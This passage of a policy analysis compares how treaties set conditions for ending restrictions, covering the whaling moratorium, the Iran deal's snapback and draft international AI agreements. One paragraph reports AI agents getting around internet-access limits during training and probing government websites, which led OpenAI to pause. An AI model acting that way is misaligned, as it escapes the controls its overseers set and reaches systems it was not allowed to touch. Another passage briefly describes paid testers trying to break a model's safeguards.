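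### How far seven cases can carry the inference

| Case | What the clause required | Who could block it alone at the start | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tlatelolco, 1967 | Every state in the region and several outside powers, but each signatory could waive this for itself | Nobody, for states that waived | In force for some in 14 months, for all in 2002 |
| Law of the Sea, 1982 | Any 60 states | Nobody | In force in 1994, after a rewrite |
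| Kyoto, 1997 | 55 parties and 55 per cent of industrial emissions | Nobody; Russia from 2001 | In force in 2005 |
| Paris, 2015 | 55 parties and 55 per cent of world emissions | Nobody | In force in 2016 |
| START II, 1993 | Both states | Either | Abandoned in 2002 |
| Adapted conventional forces treaty, 1999 | All 30 states | Any of the 30 | Never in force |
| Test ban, 1996 | 44 named states | Any of the 44 | Not in force |

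In this table, the three treaties with a veto at the start are the three that failed. If vetoes had nothing to do with the results, the chance of this match would be 1 in 35. But many other features of the treaties could also be tested. With ten unrelated features, each present in three of the treaties, the chance that at least one would match the failures perfectly is about 25 per cent. The seven treaties are also not a random sample, because they became well known for how they turned out.

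Two treaties not in the table also break the rule. The Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and 40 other states, and it took effect in under two years. Each of the three named states had a veto, but they had largely written the treaty and wanted it. New START needed ratification by both the United States and Russia, and it took effect within a year. A veto seems to endanger a treaty mainly when its holder dislikes the treaty or wants something else more, and it was already clear in 1996 that this was true of India.

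Linking ratification to another dispute does not always prevent it either. Russia's ratification of Kyoto was tied to its trade talks, and the link helped because the European Union was able and willing to give Russia what it wanted. Such links failed when Clinton could not get the Senate's consent to the missile-defence agreements and when Russia would not withdraw its troops from Moldova.

The four successes were also easier in other ways. The seabed rules governed an industry that did not yet exist, Paris let each country choose its own target, and most of Tlatelolco's early members had no weapons programme to give up. Unlike the test ban, none of them required a great power to abandon a military option it still wanted. A better entry-into-force clause might not have brought the holdouts into the test ban, but it could have bound the states that had already ratified.

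## 1982–2025: Restrictions that were meant to end

If states promised to lift limits on frontier AI, the limits would stay in place until something ended them. The closest precedents are the ban on commercial whaling and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran. The International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits at zero from 1986 and promised to review them by 1990, but the zero limit is still in its rules. The Iran deal instead set dates for restrictions to end, and governments now disagree about whether anything ended on the last of those dates.

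### Zero "and thereafter"

A 1946 convention created the Commission to conserve whale stocks and so make possible an orderly whaling industry. Its catch limits are in a document called the Schedule, which members can change only with three quarters of the votes cast. In 1982, members voted to halt commercial whaling by 25 to 7, with 5 abstentions, one vote more than the 24 they needed.

The new paragraph 10(e), reproduced in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule*, set catch limits for all stocks at zero for the 1986 coastal season and the 1985/86 open-sea season "and thereafter". The Commission would keep the decision under review and, by 1990 at the latest, carry out a comprehensive assessment of its effects on whale stocks and consider setting other limits.

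By 1990 the Commission had to study the whales and consider a change, but it did not have to allow any whaling. This was an obligation of conduct. The words "and thereafter" meant that the zero catch limit would continue if members did nothing. If members had set the limit for only five seasons, its supporters would have needed another three-quarters vote to renew it.

Members had different reasons for voting yes. The International Whaling Commission's *The 'moratorium'* describes the decision as a pause. The available data were too uncertain for the method then used to set catch limits, but members also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all, which better data could not settle. A government that opposed whaling on principle could therefore vote with one that only wanted better data, and neither had to say when it would be satisfied.

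### The method arrived, the inspectors did not

Scientists had assessed only some of the stocks by 1990, but they were also developing a new way to set catch limits. Hammond and Donovan (2024) report in *The Revised Management Procedure Of The International Whaling Commission* that the work took eight years. The procedure needs only the record of past catches and survey estimates of current numbers. It allows a smaller catch when the estimates are less certain, and none from a stock below 54 per cent of its original size.

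Before adopting the method, members of the Commission asked at their 1992 meeting in Glasgow for a monitoring scheme within which they would set quotas. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that 16 of the 28 countries present voted for this compromise and 11 abstained. Only Norway voted against, because it wanted to end the moratorium immediately. Philip Hammond, who chaired the Scientific Committee, resigned in 1993 because the Commission had not yet accepted the method.

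The Commission accepted it in 1994, and commercial whaling seemed likely to return soon. Animal People's *Whales for missiles*, an article in an animal-protection newspaper, put the end of the moratorium perhaps less than a year away. But the procedure was only part of a larger package, the Revised Management Scheme. According to the International Whaling Commission's *Resolution on the Revised Management Scheme* (2000), three elements were still missing:

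- an effective observation and inspection scheme;
- arrangements to keep total catches within the limits over time;
- the text that would write the procedure and the rest of the scheme into the Schedule.

The third element gave opponents an extra chance to block a return to whaling, because any addition to the Schedule needs three quarters of the votes. Even a finished scheme would not by itself have ended the moratorium. In its annual report for 1999, the International Whaling Commission noted that members had to complete the inspection system before they would "consider" limits other than zero.

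Governments argued about who should pay for observers, how to trace whale meat to a legal catch, and whether adopting the inspection scheme should end the moratorium automatically. The International Whaling Commission's *Chronological Overview* records that members had acknowledged an impasse by the 2007 meeting in Anchorage. They have not agreed on a scheme since.

### How the whaling states got out

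The 1946 convention lets a member opt out of a change to the Schedule by objecting in time. Norway, Japan and the Soviet Union all objected to paragraph 10(e). Norway never withdrew its objection, so the zero catch limit has not bound it, and it resumed commercial whaling in 1993.

Japan withdrew its objection, effective from the 1987/88 season, and began whaling under permits for scientific research. It also asked every year for an interim quota of 50 minke whales for its coastal communities, and the International Whaling Commission refused again in 1999. Friedheim (1996), in *Moderation in the Pursuit of Justice*, notes that Japan's tactics puzzled outsiders because they seemed likely to produce a result Japan did not want.

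Iceland had not objected in 1982, so it left the Commission in 1992 and rejoined ten years later with a reservation to paragraph 10(e). It promised not to allow commercial whaling before 2006, or after that while talks on the scheme were making progress, and so in effect set its own long-stop date. Several members protested that a state could not leave and return on better terms, but Iceland resumed whaling in 2006.

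In September 2018 Japan proposed letting whaling resume for abundant stocks and making the Schedule easier to amend. The proposal lost by 41 votes to 27. Changing the Schedule would have taken 51 of those 68 votes, so the 41 opponents would also have been too few to impose the moratorium. If members had voted the same way on the moratorium itself, the Commission in 2018 would have kept whichever rule it already had. Japan left on 30 June 2019 and began commercial whaling in its own waters the next day.

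As a result, all three countries can hunt whales commercially without international inspectors. Supporters of the moratorium can fairly point out that these countries kill far fewer whales than the fleets of the early 1980s did, and that Japan stopped hunting in the Antarctic when it left the International Whaling Commission. The moratorium mostly worked for people who wanted fewer whales killed, but not for those who wanted whaling under common rules.

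### Moved goalposts or justified distrust

Whaling governments have a good textual argument that their opponents changed the condition. Paragraph 10(e) mentions scientific advice and an assessment of stocks, but not inspection. The Commission added inspection in 1992 through a resolution, which needs only a simple majority. Lifting the zero catch limit needs three quarters, so a simple majority could keep adding conditions that whaling governments would need a larger majority to overcome.

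Opponents also found new reasons as the scientific ones weakened. A history published by FAO, the UN's food agency, lists the growth of whale-watching, the idea that whales belong to all humanity, and the view that commercial whaling is inherently inhumane. No inspection scheme could resolve these objections. In 2018 a majority of members adopted a declaration that commercial whaling was no longer necessary.

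Distrust of the whalers was also well founded. The International Whaling Commission's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) records that the Soviet Union had significantly under-reported its catches, including substantial numbers of blue, humpback and right whales. The new method used past catches to work out how many whales a stock could lose, so false reports could lead scientists to set a limit that looked safe but was too high.

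The Soviet disclosures explain why governments that might have accepted whaling were unwilling to drop the demand for inspectors. The disclosures came after the Glasgow vote, so they could not have prompted the Commission's first request for a monitoring scheme. Many members had already suspected cheating for years by then.

Both explanations are probably right about different members. The inspection scheme was a real condition for some, while others opposed whaling on principle. A blocking minority needs just over a quarter of the votes, and by the 2000s the governments opposed on principle very likely had that many. If Norway and Japan had accepted observers on every boat, they might have won over the cautious members and still lost the vote.

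### Whichever comes first

The Iran deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, was a political agreement like the North Korean one of 1994. In July 2015, Iran agreed with China, France, Germany, Russia, Britain, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear work in return for relief from sanctions. The UN Security Council then made the UN part of the timetable binding in *Resolution 2231 (2015)*. *Annex V*, published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), sets out the sequence of steps, and the Arms Control Association's *The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) at a Glance* gives the calendar dates.

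| Date | What was due | What it depended on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 18 October 2015, "Adoption Day" | The deal takes effect | 90 days after the Council's endorsement |
| 16 January 2016, "Implementation Day" | Most nuclear-related sanctions end or stop applying | The IAEA verifies a list of Iranian steps |
| 18 October 2020 | UN limits on conventional arms end | Five years, or the IAEA's "Broader Conclusion" if earlier |
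| 18 October 2023, "Transition Day" | UN missile limits and remaining EU nuclear sanctions end | Eight years, or the Broader Conclusion if earlier |
| 18 October 2025, "Termination Day" | Resolution 2231 ends and the Council closes the file | Ten years, unless the old sanctions have returned |
| 16 January 2031 | Fifteen-year limits on Iran's nuclear programme end | A date only |

The January 2016 step, like the whaling moratorium, had a condition but no date, and Iran met the condition within three months. The condition was a checklist of physical tasks, a single agency judged whether Iran had completed them, and every party wanted Iran to succeed.

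The Broader Conclusion, the IAEA's finding that all nuclear material in a country remains in peaceful activities, was far more demanding because it required inspectors to be confident that nothing was hidden, as well as to check the declared sites. The negotiators could not know whether the agency would ever reach it for Iran, so they added a date and the words "whichever is earlier". The release would then come on that date at the latest, and sooner if the agency reached its conclusion first.

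This was a real concession to Iran. A hostile government could not delay the end of a UN restriction merely by disputing the inspectors' evidence. To keep the restriction in place, it had to be a participant in the deal, allege a serious breach and trigger the return of the old UN sanctions, which would cancel the remaining end dates. The other side accepted the risk that a restriction might end while the inspectors were still unsatisfied, as happened in 2023.

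### October 2023: the date arrives first

President Trump took the United States out of the deal in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. From 2019 Iran exceeded the nuclear limits in stages, and talks on reviving the deal failed. By September 2023 its stock of enriched uranium was more than 18 times the permitted amount, according to the UK government's *E3 statement ahead of Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Transition Day* (2023). Nobody expected a Broader Conclusion, but the eight-year period would end on 18 October.

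The UN missile restrictions ended that day. In *Joint Statement on UN Security Council resolution 2231 Transition Day* (2023), published by the German Federal Foreign Office, nearly fifty governments said the resolution had assumed Iran would restore confidence in its nuclear programme, and that this "has not happened." They promised to keep intercepting missile shipments under their own laws. Davenport (2023) pointed out in *UN Missile Sanctions on Iran Expire* that Russia could now legally buy Iranian missiles and drones, though she also reported evidence that Iran had already sent Russia drones in violation of the resolution.

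The EU and Britain kept the sanctions they had been due to lift. The UK government's *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPoA) Transition Day* (2023) lists what Britain should have ended, including 84 UN and 112 British designations of people and organisations, as well as arms and missile embargoes. Russia accused the Europeans and Americans of contempt for international law. Iran had cancelled an IAEA inspector's permission to enter the country, immediately after the Europeans announced their decision in September.

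The timetable did not make Transition Day depend on Iran's compliance. The European governments relied instead on the deal's dispute procedure, which they had started in January 2020. It allows a party to stop performing some of its commitments if a serious breach by the other side remains unresolved. Iran had used the same procedure to justify exceeding the limits after the United States left the deal. Each side could therefore cite someone else's earlier breach, and the date in the text determined only what happened at the UN.

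### The sanctions return

France, Germany and Britain had a stronger tool that they did not use in 2023. Under paragraphs 11 and 12 of Resolution 2231, any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance". The mechanism, usually called snapback, then worked as follows:

1. The Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue the sanctions relief.
2. If it adopted one, the relief continued.
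3. If it did not, the old UN sanctions applied again at the end of the thirtieth day.

Normally any of the Council's five permanent members can veto new sanctions. Here the vote was on keeping the relief, so a veto would bring the sanctions back. Russia and China therefore could not use their vetoes to protect Iran, and any one of the three European governments could start the process alone. Under paragraph 9, if the sanctions returned, the remaining end dates would no longer apply.

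The power itself was due to expire with the resolution on 18 October 2025. Because the process took 30 days, the Europeans had to start it by about mid-September or lose the power for good. They gave notice on 28 August. EEAS's *Nuclear Agreement* describes intensive talks with Iran during the 30 days about conditions for extending the resolution, but the talks failed.

On 19 September the Council rejected a draft to continue the relief, with 4 votes in favour, 9 against and 2 abstentions, the United Nations reported. Russia and China then proposed extending the deal and the resolution by six months, to 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Vote on a Draft Resolution to Delay the "Snapback" of UN Sanctions* (2025). That draft failed by the same vote on 26 September, and the sanctions returned at midnight GMT the following night. The EU restored its own measures on 29 September.

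The approaching expiry date seems to have hastened the decision. Iran had been over the limits for six years, and the Europeans could have given notice at any time. While they still had that power, waiting had few drawbacks and let them keep threatening to use it. In August 2025 they had only a few weeks left before it expired. A reinstatement clause that expires on the same day as the restriction gives its holders a reason to use it just before the restriction's promised end.

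### Has the resolution expired?

On 18 October 2025 Iran declared that every provision of Resolution 2231 had ended, in the *Press Statement on the Expiration of United Nations Security Council Resolution 2231* (2025), reproduced by Iran Watch. China and Russia joined Iran in a letter that made the same claim and cited the ten-year limit in paragraph 8, as Iran Daily reported in *Iran, China, Russia affirm termination of UNSC Resolution 2231*. The Western governments held that this limit had lapsed three weeks earlier, when the old sanctions came back.

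The outcome depends on whether the notice of 28 August was valid. Russia argued at a Council meeting in March 2026 that France, Germany and Britain had lost the right to give that notice through "chronic violations" of the deal, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over 'Snapback' Sanctions*. This argument resembles the Chorzów Factory principle that a party may not profit from its own wrong. China added that the American withdrawal had caused the crisis.

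The Europeans have the stronger argument on the text. Paragraph 11 requires a participant to believe there is significant non-performance, but does not require it to have fully complied itself. The three governments were still participants, unlike the United States, which had left the deal. They had also kept the sanctions relief granted in 2016 in place, though they withheld the relief due in 2023. But the Russian objection is not frivolous, and no tribunal has ruled on it.

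Russia and China have obstructed the sanctions in ways that the snapback rules did not prevent. The Security Council's committee on Iran has no chair and cannot work. In April 2026 Russia and China rejected eight candidates for the panel of experts meant to monitor violations, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026). On 17 September they vetoed a one-year extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 Council members supported it.

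Britain's ambassador replied that the sanctions "remain fully in force", which is right if the snapback was valid. In practice, each government now decides for itself whether to enforce them. The drafters in 2015 had protected the return of the sanctions from a veto, but not the appointment of the people who would monitor them. An AI agreement whose limits could return automatically would need its inspectors to return automatically too.

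### What a date changes

Let D be a fixed date and F the date when inspectors or scientists make the required finding, with F infinite if they never do.

| Design | When the restriction ends | If the finding never comes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding only | F | It continues indefinitely |
| Whichever is earlier | The smaller of D and F | It ends on D |
| Whichever is later | The larger of D and F | It continues indefinitely |

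The whaling moratorium was stricter than a "finding only" rule, because a finding only entitled members to vote on lifting the ban. Iran's missile restrictions were set to end on a fixed date or upon a finding, whichever was earlier. Neither case used "whichever is later", which would guarantee a minimum period of restriction but leave its end as uncertain as that of the whaling ban.

The designs also give the restricted party different reasons to cooperate. Under "whichever is earlier", cooperating can only make the restriction end sooner. Iran would have been freed from the missile restrictions two years early if the IAEA had needed six years of full access to reach its Broader Conclusion, but would have gained nothing if it had needed eight. The threat of snapback was the only deterrent to refusing. A restriction that ends only on a finding gives a stronger reason to cooperate, but only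 while the restricted party believes that meeting the condition will end the restriction. Japan eventually stopped believing this and left.

When a restriction has an end date, a minority can still keep it in place, but has to do more to achieve that. Just over a quarter of the votes could keep the whaling ban in place, and the opponents of whaling only had to withhold their consent. Talks on the inspection scheme went on for thirteen years before members acknowledged the impasse. One government's notice and one veto could stop the release promised to Iran, but the European governments had to act before a deadline, state their reasons and defend them in two public votes.

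## 2023–2026: How proposed AI agreements would end, tested against the record

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but the laboratories carried on. On 22 October 2025 the institute released a much shorter statement that set conditions instead of a minimum number of months. Its signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, according to Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025).

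Signatories to a statement published by the Future of Life Institute want to ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly more capable than humans. The ban is "not lifted before there is" a wide consensus among scientists that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in". A signatory stressed in Asia Times that this was not a call for a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023.

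The words "not lifted before" make the two conditions necessary but not sufficient. Governments could keep the ban even after finding that scientists agreed and the public approved, much as the whaling commission accepted a method for setting catch limits but left them at zero. The statement also does not specify which scientists count, how many dissenters would rule out a consensus, or how to measure public buy-in.

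A one-sentence petition can't fairly be expected to include voting rules, but its vagueness probably helped to assemble such an odd coalition. People who expect superintelligence to become safe one day could sign alongside people who never want it, and neither group had to say what conditions would satisfy them. The whaling moratorium won its votes in the same way.

### Two draft treaties with no end date

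The following month, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement to implement such a ban, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban any training run above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps used to train a model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. The draft would also restrict research into better algorithms and require owners to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities.

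Scher and colleagues want these limits to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which could take decades. They suggest that the conditions for lifting the limits might include:

- a strong field of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, with years of solved problems behind it;
- an established consensus that the methods for aligning superintelligence work;
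- strong controls on misuse and proliferation;
- a cautious, globally monitored project to develop AI.

Governments might add requirements on unemployment, concentration of power or international stability. But this list appears only in the accompanying paper, and the draft's fifteen articles contain no condition for lifting the limits. Article XV gives the agreement unlimited duration. Article XIV lets an Executive Council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, amend it by consensus. Other countries in the agreement may recommend amendments, but the Council need not adopt them. They may also attend a review conference every three years.

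In their commentary on Article XIV, Scher and colleagues defend the consensus requirement as protection against short-term pressure to relax the limits. They also think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough.

An impatient member could withdraw by citing extraordinary events and giving 12 months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. If it later seemed to be pursuing superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military force.

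The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, has its own draft treaty online, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its training limits are the same, and its *Article XV* has the same unlimited duration and serious consequences for withdrawal. The main difference is who makes the decisions. The book's treaty would create an agency with a council of 15 governments, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected ones, none with a veto.

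A majority of the council members voting could raise the training limit if the agency's staff proposed it. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes might be enough. Two thirds of the council could exempt particular uses, such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles. Changing the articles themselves, including the ban on superintelligence, is far harder. Under the book's *Article XIV*, every party must accept the change, and a single rejection within 90 days would stop even an amendment the council had recommended.

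These rules could conflict. A majority of the council might raise the training limit so far that the ban on superintelligence meant little in practice. A party could object that this was a fundamental revision, which needs everyone's consent, but it would have to take its complaint to the same council. The drafters say that they are not well versed in international law and that governments should treat their text as an illustration.

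### Finke's search for a lifting condition

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, takes up the question that both drafts leave to future governments. Finke, a researcher at ETH Zürich, looked at how eight earlier agreements provide for their own end:

- the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922;
- the Non-Proliferation Treaty;
- the Biological Weapons Convention;
- the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences;
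- the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, with its Montreal Protocol;
- the 1991 Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START);
- the Paris Agreement;
- the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons.

None of these treaties has specific criteria for ending it once it has achieved its purpose. They have a fixed term, a right to withdraw, or both. START, for example, had a 15-year term that could be extended by five years at a time, and either side could leave earlier if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests.

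Finke's eight cases do not include the whaling moratorium or the Iran deal, both of which tied the end of a restriction to a scientific or technical finding. The result therefore shows that conditions for lifting restrictions are rare in well-known arms-control and environmental treaties, but not that governments have never tried them.

Finke assumes an agreement among NATO's members and China that caps the computing power used for training. The parties could not shut down one another's chips, so they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. The cap would rise in steps, and Finke uses "relaxation condition" for whatever permits a step. A good condition should pass four tests:

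1. Accuracy: it should be met only if the risks have really been dealt with, even when companies try to satisfy it on paper and others try to keep it unmet.
2. Verifiability: all parties should be able to tell, from evidence they trust, when it has been met.
3. Preservation of sovereignty: it should leave a government a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
4. Precedent: similar conditions should have worked in earlier agreements.

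Finke gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades seven approaches.

| Approach | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No lifting condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal for extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
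| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers safety research and society's ability to cope with powerful AI. It scores best on accuracy, but Finke's examples show how hard it would be to measure. One possible test is to pay people to break a model's safeguards. In a trial that Finke describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying, and none got harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A government that had lifted a limit after the closed trial would have acted too soon.

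Counting incidents would be easier. One database lists 370 AI-related incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. But anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause incidents on purpose, and a low count under the limits would be weak evidence of what would happen without them. If ending the limits required a global AI project, any state the project needed as a member could keep the limits in force by staying out.

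Finke recommends a procedure for setting conditions rather than choosing among these. The agreement would last five years, during which the parties would set up a new organisation to propose conditions for lifting the limits and later judge whether they had been met. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A party could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice.

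The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, whose members committed to research on the ozone layer and agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke reverses the order by putting the limits first and having the parties work out how to relax them while they are in force.

Finke bases the notice period on a scenario in which a state outside the agreement buys enough chips to catch up and starts building. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so Finke wants the parties to be free to respond within that time. Most of the 86 international agreements examined in one study had longer notice periods. A short period protects a state that leaves, but gives the others only four months to prepare for an unrestricted rival. The MIRI draft would give them a year. Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic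 chance of developing frontier AI.

The recommendation does not make clear what happens if the parties can agree on neither the conditions nor an extension. The natural reading is that the agreement ends, in which case a single government could escape the limits by refusing both. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of parties approve the conditions if unanimity looks too unlikely, but does not say which parties.

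### Conditions that governments and companies have tried

The European Union considered a triggering condition for AI rules and then dropped it. Its AI Act would have imposed duties on many "high-risk" systems, such as those used in employment, education and border control, from 2 August 2026. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were late. In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* proposed linking the start of these duties to the availability of standards or other support.

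Under this proposal, the duties would apply six months after the Commission decided that adequate standards were in place, as William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025) explains. For AI built into regulated products, the period would be 12 months. Cooley (2025), another law firm, pointed out that there was no clear test of adequacy. The duties would start by 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for products at the latest, even if the Commission had not made that decision.

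The final law replaced this arrangement with a fixed timeline using the same two dates. The Council, which represents the member states, adopted the law on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, *Timeline*), less than five weeks before the original deadline. The announcement in the EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* emphasises legal certainty. The European Commission expects the later dates to help ensure that standards are ready before the rules apply.

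This condition would have started a restriction, so the companies waiting for it were better off while it stayed unmet. The episode suggests that legislators prefer a fixed date to a vague condition when thousands of companies have to plan around it. Dates can still change, and the EU postponed the duties for stand-alone systems by 16 months through its ordinary legislative procedure. In a treaty that could be amended only by unanimous agreement, a date would be much harder to change, even if it was badly chosen.

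AI companies have set conditions for themselves. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that pledge in a new version of its safety policy that took effect in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Pakistan made a similar argument about the test ban in 1996. An international agreement could address the worry about competitors by binding them too, which a company's own policy cannot do.

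In September 2026 OpenAI said it would pause training, and much other work, on its most capable models. Press accounts differ on the cause. The Press Trust of India described an agent that got around limits on internet access during training, while AP cited incidents in which agents had probed American government websites. According to AP, OpenAI will resume when it is confident that it has additional safeguards in place. The pause therefore has no end date and depends on OpenAI's own confidence, which no outsider has to confirm. OpenAI had already paused part of its training for two weeks that summer and decided for itself when to restart.

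Nobody outside the company can delay the end of such a pause, so it will not get stuck like the test ban. The danger is instead that commercial pressure will affect the company's judgement about when to end it. Finke encourages companies to develop their existing conditions for releasing models into conditions that an international agreement could use. Given Anthropic's revision, governments that use these conditions would be wise to write them into the agreement itself rather than refer to a company policy.

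### The proposals on five points

The nuclear, whaling and Iranian cases suggest checking five things in any promise to lift a limit: what applies if no decision is made, who decides, how many can block the decision, whether a date is set, and what the side waiting for the limit to end can withhold.

| | October 2025 statement | Scher and colleagues | The book's treaty | Finke |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
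| Default | Ban continues | Limits continue | Limits continue | Agreement apparently ends after five years |
| Who decides | Not specified | The United States and China | The council for training limits; all parties for the ban | The parties choose conditions; a new organisation judges them |
| Who can block lifting | Unclear | Either of the two | A council majority for training limits; any party for the ban | Nobody, if the term runs out without agreement |
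| Date | None | None | None | Five years, or seven if extended |
| What the waiting side can withhold | Public support | Consent to inspections, but only for the two powers | Little after joining | Agreement to an extension |

In three of the four proposals, the limits continue if governments do nothing, so the likely failure is that they outlast their purpose, as some members of the whaling commission believe has happened with whaling. Under the fourth, Finke's, the limits would end too soon if the parties quarrelled. Which failure is worse depends on how dangerous unrestricted AI would be, and studying treaty clauses will not settle that.

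MIRI's *Summary* of the draft agreement confirms that the Executive Council acts by unanimous consensus. Requiring two governments' consent is much better than requiring 44, and any workable agreement would probably need both the United States and China anyway. But either could withhold its consent to lifting the limits to gain something in an unrelated dispute over trade or Taiwan. NATO members used their consent this way when they refused to ratify new limits on conventional forces until Russian troops left Moldova and Georgia.

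The book's treaty gives no great power a veto over the training limit. If all 15 council members voted, eight would have to oppose an increase to defeat it. But six members could prevent a vote by staying away, because the other nine would not make a quorum. The agency's staff could also decline to propose an increase. Any party, including one with no AI industry, could withhold its agreement on the ban itself.

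Both drafts provide for a review conference every three years, but these conferences could fail as often as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's have. A review helps the waiting side only if something it dislikes, or something the other side needs, depends on the result. Only Finke's proposal sets a date on which the limits could expire.

Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council must approve short-notice inspections of suspected sites by consensus. The United States or China could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, or refuse to approve inspections until the other agreed to lift the limits. Refusing would give it leverage, but would also weaken the assurance against cheating that both governments need.

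The other members would have much less to bargain with. MIRI notes that almost all advanced AI chips depend on Taiwan's TSMC and on machines from the Dutch company ASML. Those companies' governments could ask for a great deal before joining. Once the factories were under international monitoring, these governments would be in much the same position as the non-nuclear states after 1995, with no renewal to withhold.

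The drafts also favour incumbents. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, at least ten times the proposed limit. Under the MIRI draft, countries and companies could keep using existing models, while newcomers could not train anything of that size. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly favoured its five nuclear-weapon states. Most of the incumbents are in the United States and China, the two countries whose governments would decide when the limits ended.

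### Where the nuclear comparison fails

India's government could choose to ratify the test ban next year, but no government can choose to make alignment research succeed. If a condition for lifting AI limits stayed unmet, outsiders would find it hard to tell whether a state was obstructing it or scientists had not solved the problem. AI researchers do not yet agree on what would count as a solution, whereas the whaling scientists knew what a successful method for setting catch limits would look like.

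A stalled limit on computing power would also weaken over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If their research restrictions failed completely and this trend continued, after five years a training run at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit would produce a model that would have needed 243 (3⁵) times as much computation at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to cut it to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, below the level at which the MIRI draft begins monitoring. A nuclear test ban has no comparable problem, because technical progress does not change what counts as a nuclear explosion.

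The consequences of a mistake also differ. A state that resumes nuclear testing can stop again, and the world has survived thirty years without a binding test ban. Scher and colleagues fear that creating a misaligned superintelligence would be irreversible, so lifting the limits too early even once might leave no chance to correct the mistake. However, while states that gave up nuclear weapons could still have nuclear power stations, limits on general-purpose AI might deprive people of medicines and economic growth. Pressure to leave the agreement would grow as these losses became clearer.

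The comparison with nuclear disarmament is too pessimistic in one respect. The nuclear powers kept their weapons while others waited for them to disarm, so they lost little by delaying. The United States and China would be subject to the AI limits they could refuse to lift, and their companies would lose revenue every year. This should make them less willing to hold out for trivial reasons. That incentive would be weaker if one of them thought a freeze preserved its lead. Finke puts the American lead over China at about seven months.

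### One clause, worked through

Suppose an agreement provides that limits on frontier AI end when three named states all support lifting them in the same annual vote. Each state has a 0.5 chance of voting to lift them in any year, independently of the other states and of its own earlier votes. All three do so in a given year with probability 0.5³, or 0.125, so the limits remain after that year's vote with probability 0.875. They remain after five annual votes with probability 0.875⁵, or about 0.51.

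Although each of these states is willing to end the limits half the time, the limits are slightly more likely than not to last more than five years, and the average wait would be eight years. Small changes in the clause can make that wait much longer or shorter.

| Rule for lifting the limits | Chance that they survive five years |
| --- | --- |
| All three states agree in the same year | 0.51 |
| The same, but one state's yearly chance is 0.05 | 0.94 |
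| Two named states agree in the same year | 0.24 |
| All three agree, and consent stands once given | 0.09 |
| Any two of the three agree in the same year | 0.03 |

The fourth rule works like ratification. A state that agrees in the first year does not have to agree again, so the others can agree later. This may be the easiest improvement to make, but a government that consented in the first year might see alarming evidence in the third and want to withdraw its consent. If the clause allowed this, the chance of survival would move back towards 0.51.

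With a long-stop date at five years, no limits could last beyond that point. But in about half of cases, the date would lift limits that at least one of the three governments had refused to lift every year until then. Some of those refusals might be tactical and others sound.

Let q be the probability that lifting the limits on that date is safe, H the harm from lifting them when it is not safe, and C the loss from keeping them when it is. If the alternative is to keep the limits, lifting them on the date is better only if q × C is greater than (1 − q) × H, that is, if q is greater than H / (H + C). If the two mistakes are equally bad, q must be above 0.5, and if lifting too early is a hundred times worse, q must be above 0.99.

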